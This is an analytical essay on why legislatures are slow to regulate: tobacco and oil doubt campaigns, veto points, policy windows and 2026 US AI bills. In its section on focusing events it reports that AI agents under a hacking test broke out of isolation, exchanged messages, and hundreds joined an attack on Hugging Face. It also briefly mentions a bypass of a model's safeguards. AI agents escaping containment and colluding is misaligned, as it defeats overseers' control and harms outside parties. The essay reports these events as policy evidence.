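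In 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report, the cigarette company Brown & Williamson drew up a proposal to put defensive text about smoking and health in its advertisements. The proposal is the most famous document in the archives. Michaels took his title from its sentence "Doubt is our product", which it followed by describing doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company later drafted such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups, according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

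The memo is not quite a confession, though people usually quote it as one. The writer, probably a marketing supervisor named Robert Pittman, also hoped to "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and the first objective in a companion document is to correct the "false conviction" that cigarettes cause cancer. He may have believed that the conviction was false. The campaign still meets the earlier definition of a doubt campaign, which depends on what the sponsors had reason to believe, because by 1969 a cigarette company had every reason to believe the Surgeon General.

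The companies later used similar methods against research on second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Thomas Bliley, a congressman, helped Philip Morris carry out a strategy the company called "sand in the gears", which delayed an EPA risk assessment for two and a half years, until December 1992. This is one of the few parts of the campaign where the delay has been measured. It also shows that when legislative lag is counted from an official assessment, a campaign that delays the assessment makes the lag look shorter.

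The tobacco industry concealed some of its opposition to regulation. Apollonio and Bero (2007), in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*, found that R.J. Reynolds created a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back in 1994 to fight federal regulation of tobacco, and hid its own role so that the coalition could attract public and legislative support. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* traces, through company files, the industry ties of J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing scholar who put his name to reports on advertising bans in 1983 and 1986 without disclosing those ties. He later agreed to testify before a committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus travel.

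Once smokers began to sue in large numbers, the companies needed a different story. Proctor told a symposium in 2007 that they were now claiming that "everyone knew but no one had proof" (Medical Xpress, *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007). That claim let them blame smokers who fell ill, but it is hard to reconcile with an advertisement assuring 43 million readers that there was no proof.

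The documents show clearly what the companies were trying to do. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. It is much harder to say how many years the campaign delayed a serious law. Brandt concludes that it undercut regulation, but the files are better evidence of the companies' plans and hopes than of why a particular senator voted as he did.

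### ExxonMobil's forecasts and its advertisements

The case against the oil industry relies more on counting documents than on a single damning memo. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and, after their 1999 merger, ExxonMobil. They coded each document by whether it treated global warming as real and caused by people, and by whether it treated it as serious and solvable. The public documents included "advertorials", paid advertisements on the opinion page of the *New York Times* that looked like editorials.

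In 2020 Supran and Oreskes published an expanded version. They searched newspaper archives for more advertisements, and eight research assistants helped sort them by relevance. Their results on the first question, whether warming is real and human-caused, were as follows.

| Type of document | Examined | Took a position | Share of those that acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
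| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements, 1989–2004 | 457 | 39 | 21% |

Of the 39 advertisements that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. The difference between document types is far too large to be due to chance. In a 2000 advertisement, ExxonMobil dismissed a US government assessment of climate change as resting on "unreliable models".

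ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup objected that the 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes covered less than 3% of the company's newspaper advertorials and conflated two separate companies. The first point is weak, because most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate. The second deserves more attention, because a company cannot deceive the public about something only another company knows, and before the merger most of the internal science came from Exxon while Mobil ran the advertisements.

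In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered with an internal Mobil report from 1983. The report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 1.7 to 3.3°C of warming, noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", and warned that national concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. So Mobil knew about the problem six years before the advertisements in the table began. The advertisements of 2000 came from the merged company, which had also inherited Exxon's research.

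Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes later examined how good the companies' private science was in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 published papers for temperature forecasts, and found 16 in 12 documents dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the forecasts, mostly with academic collaborators, and took the other four from outside work.

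They then compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They counted a forecast as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between forecast and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed, or ten of 12 if each graph or table counts only once, since several forecasts were high or low versions of the same graph. Newspapers quoted these results as a range of 63% to 83%. On average the company's scientists forecast 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists did.

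The study also gives each forecast a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from predicting no change. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than predicting no change scores below zero. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In 2000, nearly two decades after Exxon's scientists began producing these forecasts, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

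The match with later temperatures is striking, but it proves a little less than it seems to, because the forecasts were uncertain at the time and executives in 1982 could not know which of their graphs would turn out best. Five of the 12 documents were papers published in journals, so the company was not hiding all of its science, although it disputed that science in a newspaper. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. None of this justifies Raymond's statement, because his own scientists had been making reasonable predictions and publishing some of them.

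### A classification of doubt tactics

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) lists 28 tactics that such campaigns use. It covers the tobacco, coal and sugar industries; Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a think tank known for attacking climate science. Five of the tactics were common to all five groups. The table shows those five and three less common ones.

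| Tactic | Groups that used it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the design of a study | 5 of 5 | The 1954 tobacco advertisement questioned the validity of the statistics on smoking |
| Recruit reputable supporters | 5 of 5 | The cigarette companies promised a research director of national repute |
| Misrepresent data | 5 of 5 | The Marshall Institute reprinted only the part of a graph that made carbon dioxide look like a poor explanation of past temperatures, according to Oreskes and Conway |
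| Use exaggerated language | 5 of 5 | A Brown & Williamson document called the case against cigarettes the greatest libel of any product in history |
| Influence government and laws | 5 of 5 | A congressman helped Philip Morris delay the EPA's work on second-hand smoke |
| Blame other causes | 4 of 5 | The sugar industry blamed dietary fat for chronic disease |
| Hide the sponsor's involvement | 3 of 5 | R.J. Reynolds secretly created Get Government Off Our Back |
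| Attack opponents | 2 of 5 | Syngenta attacked a scientist whose research on atrazine had found harm to aquatic animals |

Goldberg and Vandenberg suggest that the five shared tactics are the most effective and the strongest sign of manufactured doubt. Their study can't really support either claim, because they did not measure whether any tactic worked and chose five groups they already regarded as guilty. Without a comparison group of honest disputes, they can't show which tactics are peculiar to dishonest ones. Scientists routinely attack one another's study designs, and health charities recruit eminent supporters and lobby for laws. Secretly creating a front group is much stronger evidence of manufactured doubt, even though fewer of the five groups did it. Goldberg and Vandenberg admit that they could not always determine the intent behind an action.

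Oreskes and Conway have better evidence that the campaigns were connected, because they trace the people involved rather than the tactics. Frederick Seitz, a physicist, advised R.J. Reynolds on its medical research grants from 1979 and helped found the Marshall Institute in 1984. Fred Singer, another physicist, attacked the science on ozone, second-hand smoke and climate change in turn. Hockett's move from sugar to tobacco is an earlier example. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes the tobacco model as a playbook that others later adopted, and in these cases we can name some of the people who spread it.

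Some of the people who helped the campaigns had motives other than money. Oreskes and Conway argue that Seitz, Singer and their colleagues were Cold War scientists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Olson's theory explains why companies paid for the campaigns, but not why these scientists were so willing to help.

### Why doubt suits a legislature

Opponents need to stop a bill at only one veto point, and raising doubt helps them do so because it gives legislators a respectable reason to wait. A committee chair who votes against a health law may have to defend that vote at the next election, but he can present a request for another study as support for science.

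Opponents also don't have to persuade many people for doubt to hold up a bill. If a bill must clear six independent stages and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is about 26% (0.8⁶). If doubt lowers the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance falls to about 12%, less than half of what it was. Real stages are not independent, since the same party leaders often control several of them, but doubt at each stage would still lower the overall chance.

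Opponents also benefit from delay itself. The imaginary rule described earlier would cost the five companies a combined $1 billion a year, so a $50 million campaign pays for itself if it postpones the rule by about 18 days, even if the rule then passes unchanged. Supporters get nothing back for the years lost to delay.

Companies can also offer legislators a substitute for a law, such as a voluntary agreement that a minister could announce as progress. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that a 1989 planning document for a major British-based tobacco company showed the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. The companies promoted them anyway, partly to head off mandatory rules and partly to gain credibility with governments.

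This account explains delay best where opponents can plausibly say that the question is open. Scientific questions nearly always are, to some degree, and no finding about the future can be certain in advance. An opponent who insists on proof of harm before a legislature acts can therefore keep asking for more evidence indefinitely. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s and helped with its campaign, later turned against the company. He called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

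### Demands for "evidence-based" AI policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use Green's remark in an argument about AI. They criticise people who oppose new rules until the evidence of harm meets a very high standard, though they are not against evidence itself. They argue that this position neglects risks that are new or hard to measure, and that it can serve the same purpose as the tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns, which they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook".

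They make the comparison through a guessing game, printing three statements with the subject blanked out and asking the reader which ones concern AI. In the first, the speaker wants no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In the second, the science is "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, the risks might justify precaution, but "current evidence suggests otherwise".

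The first statement comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965. The second comes from Fred Singer, writing about climate change in 1990. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected to SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor later vetoed.

The three statements do resemble one another, but the speakers were responding to very different evidence. By 1965 the Surgeon General had found that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence he already had. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was confident that emissions would warm the planet but expected it to take a decade or more to detect the effect beyond dispute. Singer's word "uncertain" was fair, but his conclusion that governments should therefore wait was contentious. When Lofgren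 and her colleagues wrote their letter, the experts behind the interim international report on AI still disagreed about the gravest risks.

The evidence on AI misuse was stronger by 2026, so a legislator who repeats the 2024 argument today has more evidence to answer than Lofgren did. If the demand for evidence stays the same as evidence accumulates, it begins to look like the demand cigarette companies made.

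Casper and colleagues also point to who is calling for more evidence. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which says that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The omission was a real lapse, because a legislator would want to know about such ties. It doesn't show that the five argued in bad faith, and the other twelve signed the same text.

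### Technology companies' funding of academics

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that such funding can help a company look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions and events, shape the questions that individual scientists study, and find academics who are receptive to its views.

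"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to a huge, imaginary health policy conference largely paid for by tobacco companies, with many speakers funded by them. Casper and colleagues cite the paper's finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. They add that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2023.

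A scientist who hopes for another grant may avoid a question that would embarrass the funder, even if nobody asks her to, which is a good reason to require disclosure of funding. But the comparison with tobacco is loose, because cigarette companies had little reason to pay for academic research on lung disease except to influence what people thought about smoking. Technology companies pay computer scientists largely because they want better computers and software, and most of the resulting work takes no position on whether AI is dangerous. The companies also produce some of the research on AI's dangers. Funding on this scale gives them a way to influence the evidence, but showing that they use it as the cigarette companies did requires separate evidence.

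### The objection that a similar argument does not show a similar motive

Honest people also ask for more evidence, especially when there is little of it. Such requests can help identify a doubt campaign only if dishonest opponents make them much more often than honest ones do.

Suppose nine in ten doubt campaigns call for more evidence, and so do six in ten honest opponents of a bill. An observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that an opponent is running a doubt campaign should raise that to only about 27% after hearing the opponent call for more evidence. (The calculation is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.6.) These numbers are made up, but the gap between the two groups would have to be very wide for the wording alone to prove much. Internal documents like those from the tobacco and oil companies are far better evidence. Casper and colleagues offer no equivalent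 documents for AI, and whether any exist is a separate question.

A supporter of the view might reply that motive doesn't matter, because a demand for proof that delays a needed law hurts people whether or not the person making it is sincere. This is true, and it makes the argument about AI easier to defend. It also changes the argument, because a sincere objection should be answered on the evidence, and exposing the people who raised it doesn't do that.

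Casper and colleagues warn against "a one-dimensional view of this coalition". The people they quote include Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from advanced AI. Casado's firm has an obvious financial interest in light regulation, while the Princeton researchers' objection is about method. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues want both too, but want governments to require them. They thank the paper's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, for discussions.

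## The view that legislatures are slow with or without opposition

On November 19, 2026, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates to lead the next Senate majority that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI. He did not mention lobbyists in the letter. He asked for a plan to regulate AI and suggested a Senate committee devoted to it.

Many political scientists think legislatures neglect most problems most of the time, because members can attend to only a few at once and a bill needs the consent of many people. On this view, an AI law would take years even if every AI company stayed out of politics.

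### Six stages and a two-year deadline

A bill with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent stages becomes law only about 26% of the time, even if nobody opposes it. In the United States, the stages might be a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement on a single text, and the president's signature. The 20% risk of failure at each stage could come from a crowded calendar or a quarrel over some other bill.

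A bill that fails has to start again in the next two-year Congress. If its supporters reintroduce it each time and its chance of passing stays at 26%, it will take nearly four Congresses on average, or about seven and a half years, to become law. More than half of such bills would still not be law after four years.

Party leaders influence several of the stages, so a bill they favour tends to pass all of those, and a bill they dislike tends to fail early. Suppose half of all bills have the leaders' support and a 95% chance of passing each stage, while the rest have a 65% chance. The average chance at each stage is still 80%, but about 41% of bills now become law, because 74% of the favoured half pass every stage and only 8% of the others do. Passing one stage can also make the next harder, when a concession that wins over one chamber or party loses the support of the next.

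A single stage can delay a bill that has wide support. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. The delay was brief. On December 3 the president signed a broader law on permits for energy projects, and Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that regulators will require new data centres to plan to pay for their extra demand or build their own power supply.

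The executive branch has fewer veto points and can move much faster. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in mid-June, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public worldwide. The administration lifted the controls on June 30, while members of Congress were still asking about their legal basis.

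The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this reasoning into a general theory in *Veto Players* (2002). He argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people or institutions have to agree, and as their views diverge. The theory explains the American record on AI better than the European one. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it likes, yet Britain has no frontier AI law. The European Union passed the AI Act even though it needed the agreement of both its Parliament and its member governments. Veto points can explain why a bill fails, but British ministers have not yet put a frontier AI bill before Parliament, so their delay must have an earlier cause.

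### Why laws come in bursts

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied that earlier part of the process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem when an indicator worsens or something goes wrong. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone has a use for them. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A law becomes likely when someone joins all three during what Kingdon called a policy window, which may be brief.

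On Kingdon's account, the date of an expert report is little help in predicting when a law will pass. The account predicts that the law will come soon after an election, a disaster or a change of leadership, and that it will resemble whatever proposal was ready at the time. This is hard to refute, though, because observers can usually tell that a policy window was open only after a law has passed.

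Something like a window for legislation opened and closed in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. By September 15 the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the same day that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

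The calendar appears to have been a bigger obstacle than lobbying to passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the elections as "essentially shut". John Kennedy, the Republican sponsor of a bill to require an AI "kill switch" under the companies' own control, told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them. Members were about to leave for a recess, which 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel so that the House could vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

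Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, studied much longer periods. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) traces policy on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and other subjects over decades, and finds that it usually barely changed for years and then changed a great deal in a short time. Their explanation starts from Congress's limited attention, which leads it to leave most subjects to a few committee members, agency officials and interested companies, who agree on the main questions and make small adjustments. A big change comes when the wider legislature takes an interest, often because other committees claim part of the subject.

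Civilian nuclear power is their best-known case. One joint committee of Congress and one agency promoted it through the 1950s and 1960s with little interference. Critics then turned to other committees, the courts and the states, and within a few years the industry faced very different rules.

Their account implies that the average lag is a poor guide to how long any particular law will take. In a typical year little changes, however strong the evidence, but a decade of inaction can end within months. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen tested part of this in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003). They found that change came in sharper bursts in budgets and statutes than in hearings or election results, as one would expect if the obstacles hold change back until the pressure is high.

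### When the technology changes before the law does

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can change a new technology cheaply at the start but does not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, would remain even in a legislature with no veto points.

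This view implies that most laws will come after a technology is in wide use, and that earlier laws will be weak or need frequent revision. Regulators limited leaded petrol, for example, long after drivers had come to depend on it. Early AI laws have already been revised, with Colorado replacing its law before it took effect and the European Union postponing some of its rules.

The pacing problem is the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. If two laws each take three years to pass, the one that deals with the faster-changing technology will be more out of date when it passes. Drafters may also have to start again partway through, which makes the lag longer. The pacing problem therefore predicts the worst delays for the fastest-changing technologies. It cannot explain the delay over tobacco, because the cigarette hardly changed while Congress waited. Collingridge's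 account explains tobacco better, since smoking was already widespread when the Surgeon General reported.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and two more House members from each party published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main safety rules. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would also face independent audits twice a year.

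The draft also covered research funding, school curricula, teacher training and jobs. It would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. That law's long-term renewal had already stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Each extra subject gave somebody else a reason to support or oppose the bill.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as one bill. If each of eight committees had an 80% chance of approving it, all eight would do so only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and both chambers would still have to vote. The sponsors instead split most of it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena reports that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, though the account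 is not entirely clear about whether all of them went through that committee. None had reached the House floor by September 17, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

Splitting the draft into 11 bills solved one problem, but each bill needs its own floor vote unless someone recombines them. Obernolte hoped to do that in time for a single vote in December.

The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on July 23. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and it had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In late July, Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times that he was "cautiously optimistic" about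 getting something passed and signed by the end of the year (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*). In mid-September he was still hoping for a first hearing in November.

Much of the resistance came from people who wanted stronger rules. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president called the draft's preemption clause a "generational mistake". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week of its release, and that the party was split between compromise and more sweeping regulation.

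The November elections gave Democrats a further reason to wait. Rebecca Kern, a policy journalist, observed in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that they could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting concessions from the old Congress. Suppose a legislator values a weak law at 6 and a strong one at 10. If she loses nothing by waiting a year, she will turn down the weak law when she thinks the strong one has more than a 60% chance of becoming law next year. In practice she does lose something by waiting, and the president could still veto the stronger law.

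Trahan's November outline would turn the preemption clause into a floor, let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. When Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1, Obernolte had still not agreed to her changes, and the old Congress had about a month left to pass anything. The change most likely to satisfy Democrats put the Republican sponsor's support in doubt, and the simple arithmetic leaves out this kind of dependence between stages.

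Reported lobbying against a House select panel on AI, a temporary committee for that single subject, suggests that committee leaders were also protecting their jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January 2027, had declined in October to rule out such a panel.

Senators had a similar argument. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who then chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from committees like his "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see the details first. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on December 1 he lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position.

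These disputes are good evidence for the institutional view, because several of the people involved said they wanted a law. Cruz hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, named AI among her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A chair loses influence when a subject moves out of her committee, whatever she thinks about AI or the companies that make it.

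It is less clear that a new committee would speed things up. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums on AI for senators, and his working group published its recommendations in 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI and personal data all failed in those years despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, while Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the closed-door meetings. A select committee that could study AI but not send bills to the floor would leave every existing veto point in place.

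### Whether a disaster shortens the wait

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a known problem up the political agenda. If limited attention delays laws, a law should follow such an event quickly, particularly when somebody has already written the bill. Two American drug laws are the usual examples.

In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine for infections. Its maker had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and no law required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the medicine contained none. In June 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had been considering versions of that law since 1933. One failed in the House in 1936 after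 a dispute over which agency should regulate drug advertising, and makers of patent medicines had also opposed it.

In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill on drug prices and standards after long hearings. Drug companies opposed it, and senators had badly weakened it by June 1962. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed a stronger bill, which became law in October and required companies to prove that their drugs work. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but it was already in Kefauver's bill, much as Kingdon would expect.

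The nearest equivalent for AI came in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

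Hawley then opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. More inquiries are likely, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists those that members of Congress have promised for 2027. Inquiries tend to come before laws because a committee chair can start one without the approval of the other chamber or the president.

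On September 29 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The July break-in was probably not the only reason for the accord, because other AI incidents had also happened before it was signed.

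Congress had not passed a law on the safety of AI models by December 3, twenty weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The permitting law signed on December 3 concerns the power supply of data centres. The FRONTIER Act appeared within a week or so of the disclosure, but it was developed from the June draft, so the attack cannot have produced it.

| Event | Bill in Congress when the news broke | Federal law |
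|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Food and drug bill, first introduced in 1933 | After 8 months |
| Thalidomide reports, July 1962 | Kefauver's drug bill, introduced in 1961 | After 3 months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Discussion draft; FRONTIER Act introduced a week later | None on AI safety after 20 weeks |
| Nvidia scandal, October 2026 | Three bills on chip exports, in progress for months | None after 5 weeks, but leaders had agreed to add them to a defence bill |

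Twenty weeks have passed since the break-in. Congress took less time than that to act in 1962 and more in 1938, so it is too early to say that the break-in failed to produce a law. It was also less serious than the disasters that led to those two drug laws, since nobody died and the victim was a company. The two laws make Congress look more responsive than it is, because historians remember them for having passed, and many disasters have led to no law.

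The people who wanted an AI law also disagreed about its contents. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory safety tests and limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

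Congress moved faster after a scandal about a person. On October 29, 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang later admitted to an affair with her. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 3 congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had all agreed to add three bills restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. The three bills were already written, and the defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything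 in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. The measures still had to pass both chambers. They also concern who can buy or make chips, so they would not make a model built in America safer.

### Whether opposition and slowness are separate causes

Opponents use the same veto points that make legislatures slow. Drug companies had helped to weaken Kefauver's bill in the Senate before the thalidomide disaster revived it, partly by overcoming their opposition. The small groups that Baumgartner and Jones describe include the companies with the most to lose. The dispute over preemption, which did much to delay the FRONTIER Act, exists largely because the industry wants one national rule.

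The veto-point arithmetic cannot settle whether legislatures would be slow without opposition. If a bill has a 20% chance of failing at each of six stages, 26% of bills pass, whether the failures come from chairs who are too busy or from chairs willing to do an opponent a favour.

The two causes may also amplify each other. Suppose a law takes one year with few veto points and no opposition, two years with either many veto points or strong opposition, and seven years with both. Together they add six years. Removing either the opposition or the extra veto points would save five of those years, so the six years can't be divided into separate shares for each cause.

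It would still help to compare cases in which only one of the two causes changes. If legislatures are slow regardless of opposition, bills that nobody fights should take about as long as bills that companies fight. The weather research fellowship was unopposed and took 664 days to become law. The 11 bills from the Great American AI Act, which deal largely with matters such as research and training, were also mostly unopposed, and they had not reached the floor by mid-September. But they got through committee in July, while the contested FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Obernolte also wanted to recombine the 11 bills, which may be why nobody had called a vote.

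The defence bill is evidence the other way, because the veto point was the same in two successive years but the level of opposition differed. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a measure that would have given American buyers priority for its chips. Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The measure was removed. A year later, with Nvidia in disgrace, tougher measures survived the same stage. That suggests opposition made a real difference, although the scandal also drew attention to chip exports, which would have helped the bills even if Nvidia's influence had not changed.

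Some of the cases people cite to blame procedure are ambiguous. Van Hollen backs a rule that would speed bipartisan bills to the Senate floor once a committee has approved them. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*, he cited the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a competition bill that never got a floor vote in 2022, as an example of why the Senate needs reform. But large technology companies had lobbied hard against that bill. The proposed rule would require a two-thirds majority for passage, so it would help bills that nearly everyone supports but would not have saved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which got 57 votes.

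The next Congress may provide a clearer test of whether slow procedure or organised opposition explains the delay. Saxena reports that in September Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that both the large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure rules and outside audits. If a bill limited to those measures fails in 2027 despite the large developers' support, organised opposition will be a much less convincing explanation. Slow procedure will be the weaker explanation if the bill passes quickly while rules that the developers oppose make no progress.

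## The view that waiting is often the right response

Some lawyers and economists think legislatures are usually right to leave a new technology alone. A law written too early may forbid something useful, miss the real danger and then stay in force for decades. On this view, a bill that dies in committee is often no great loss, regardless of who blocked it.

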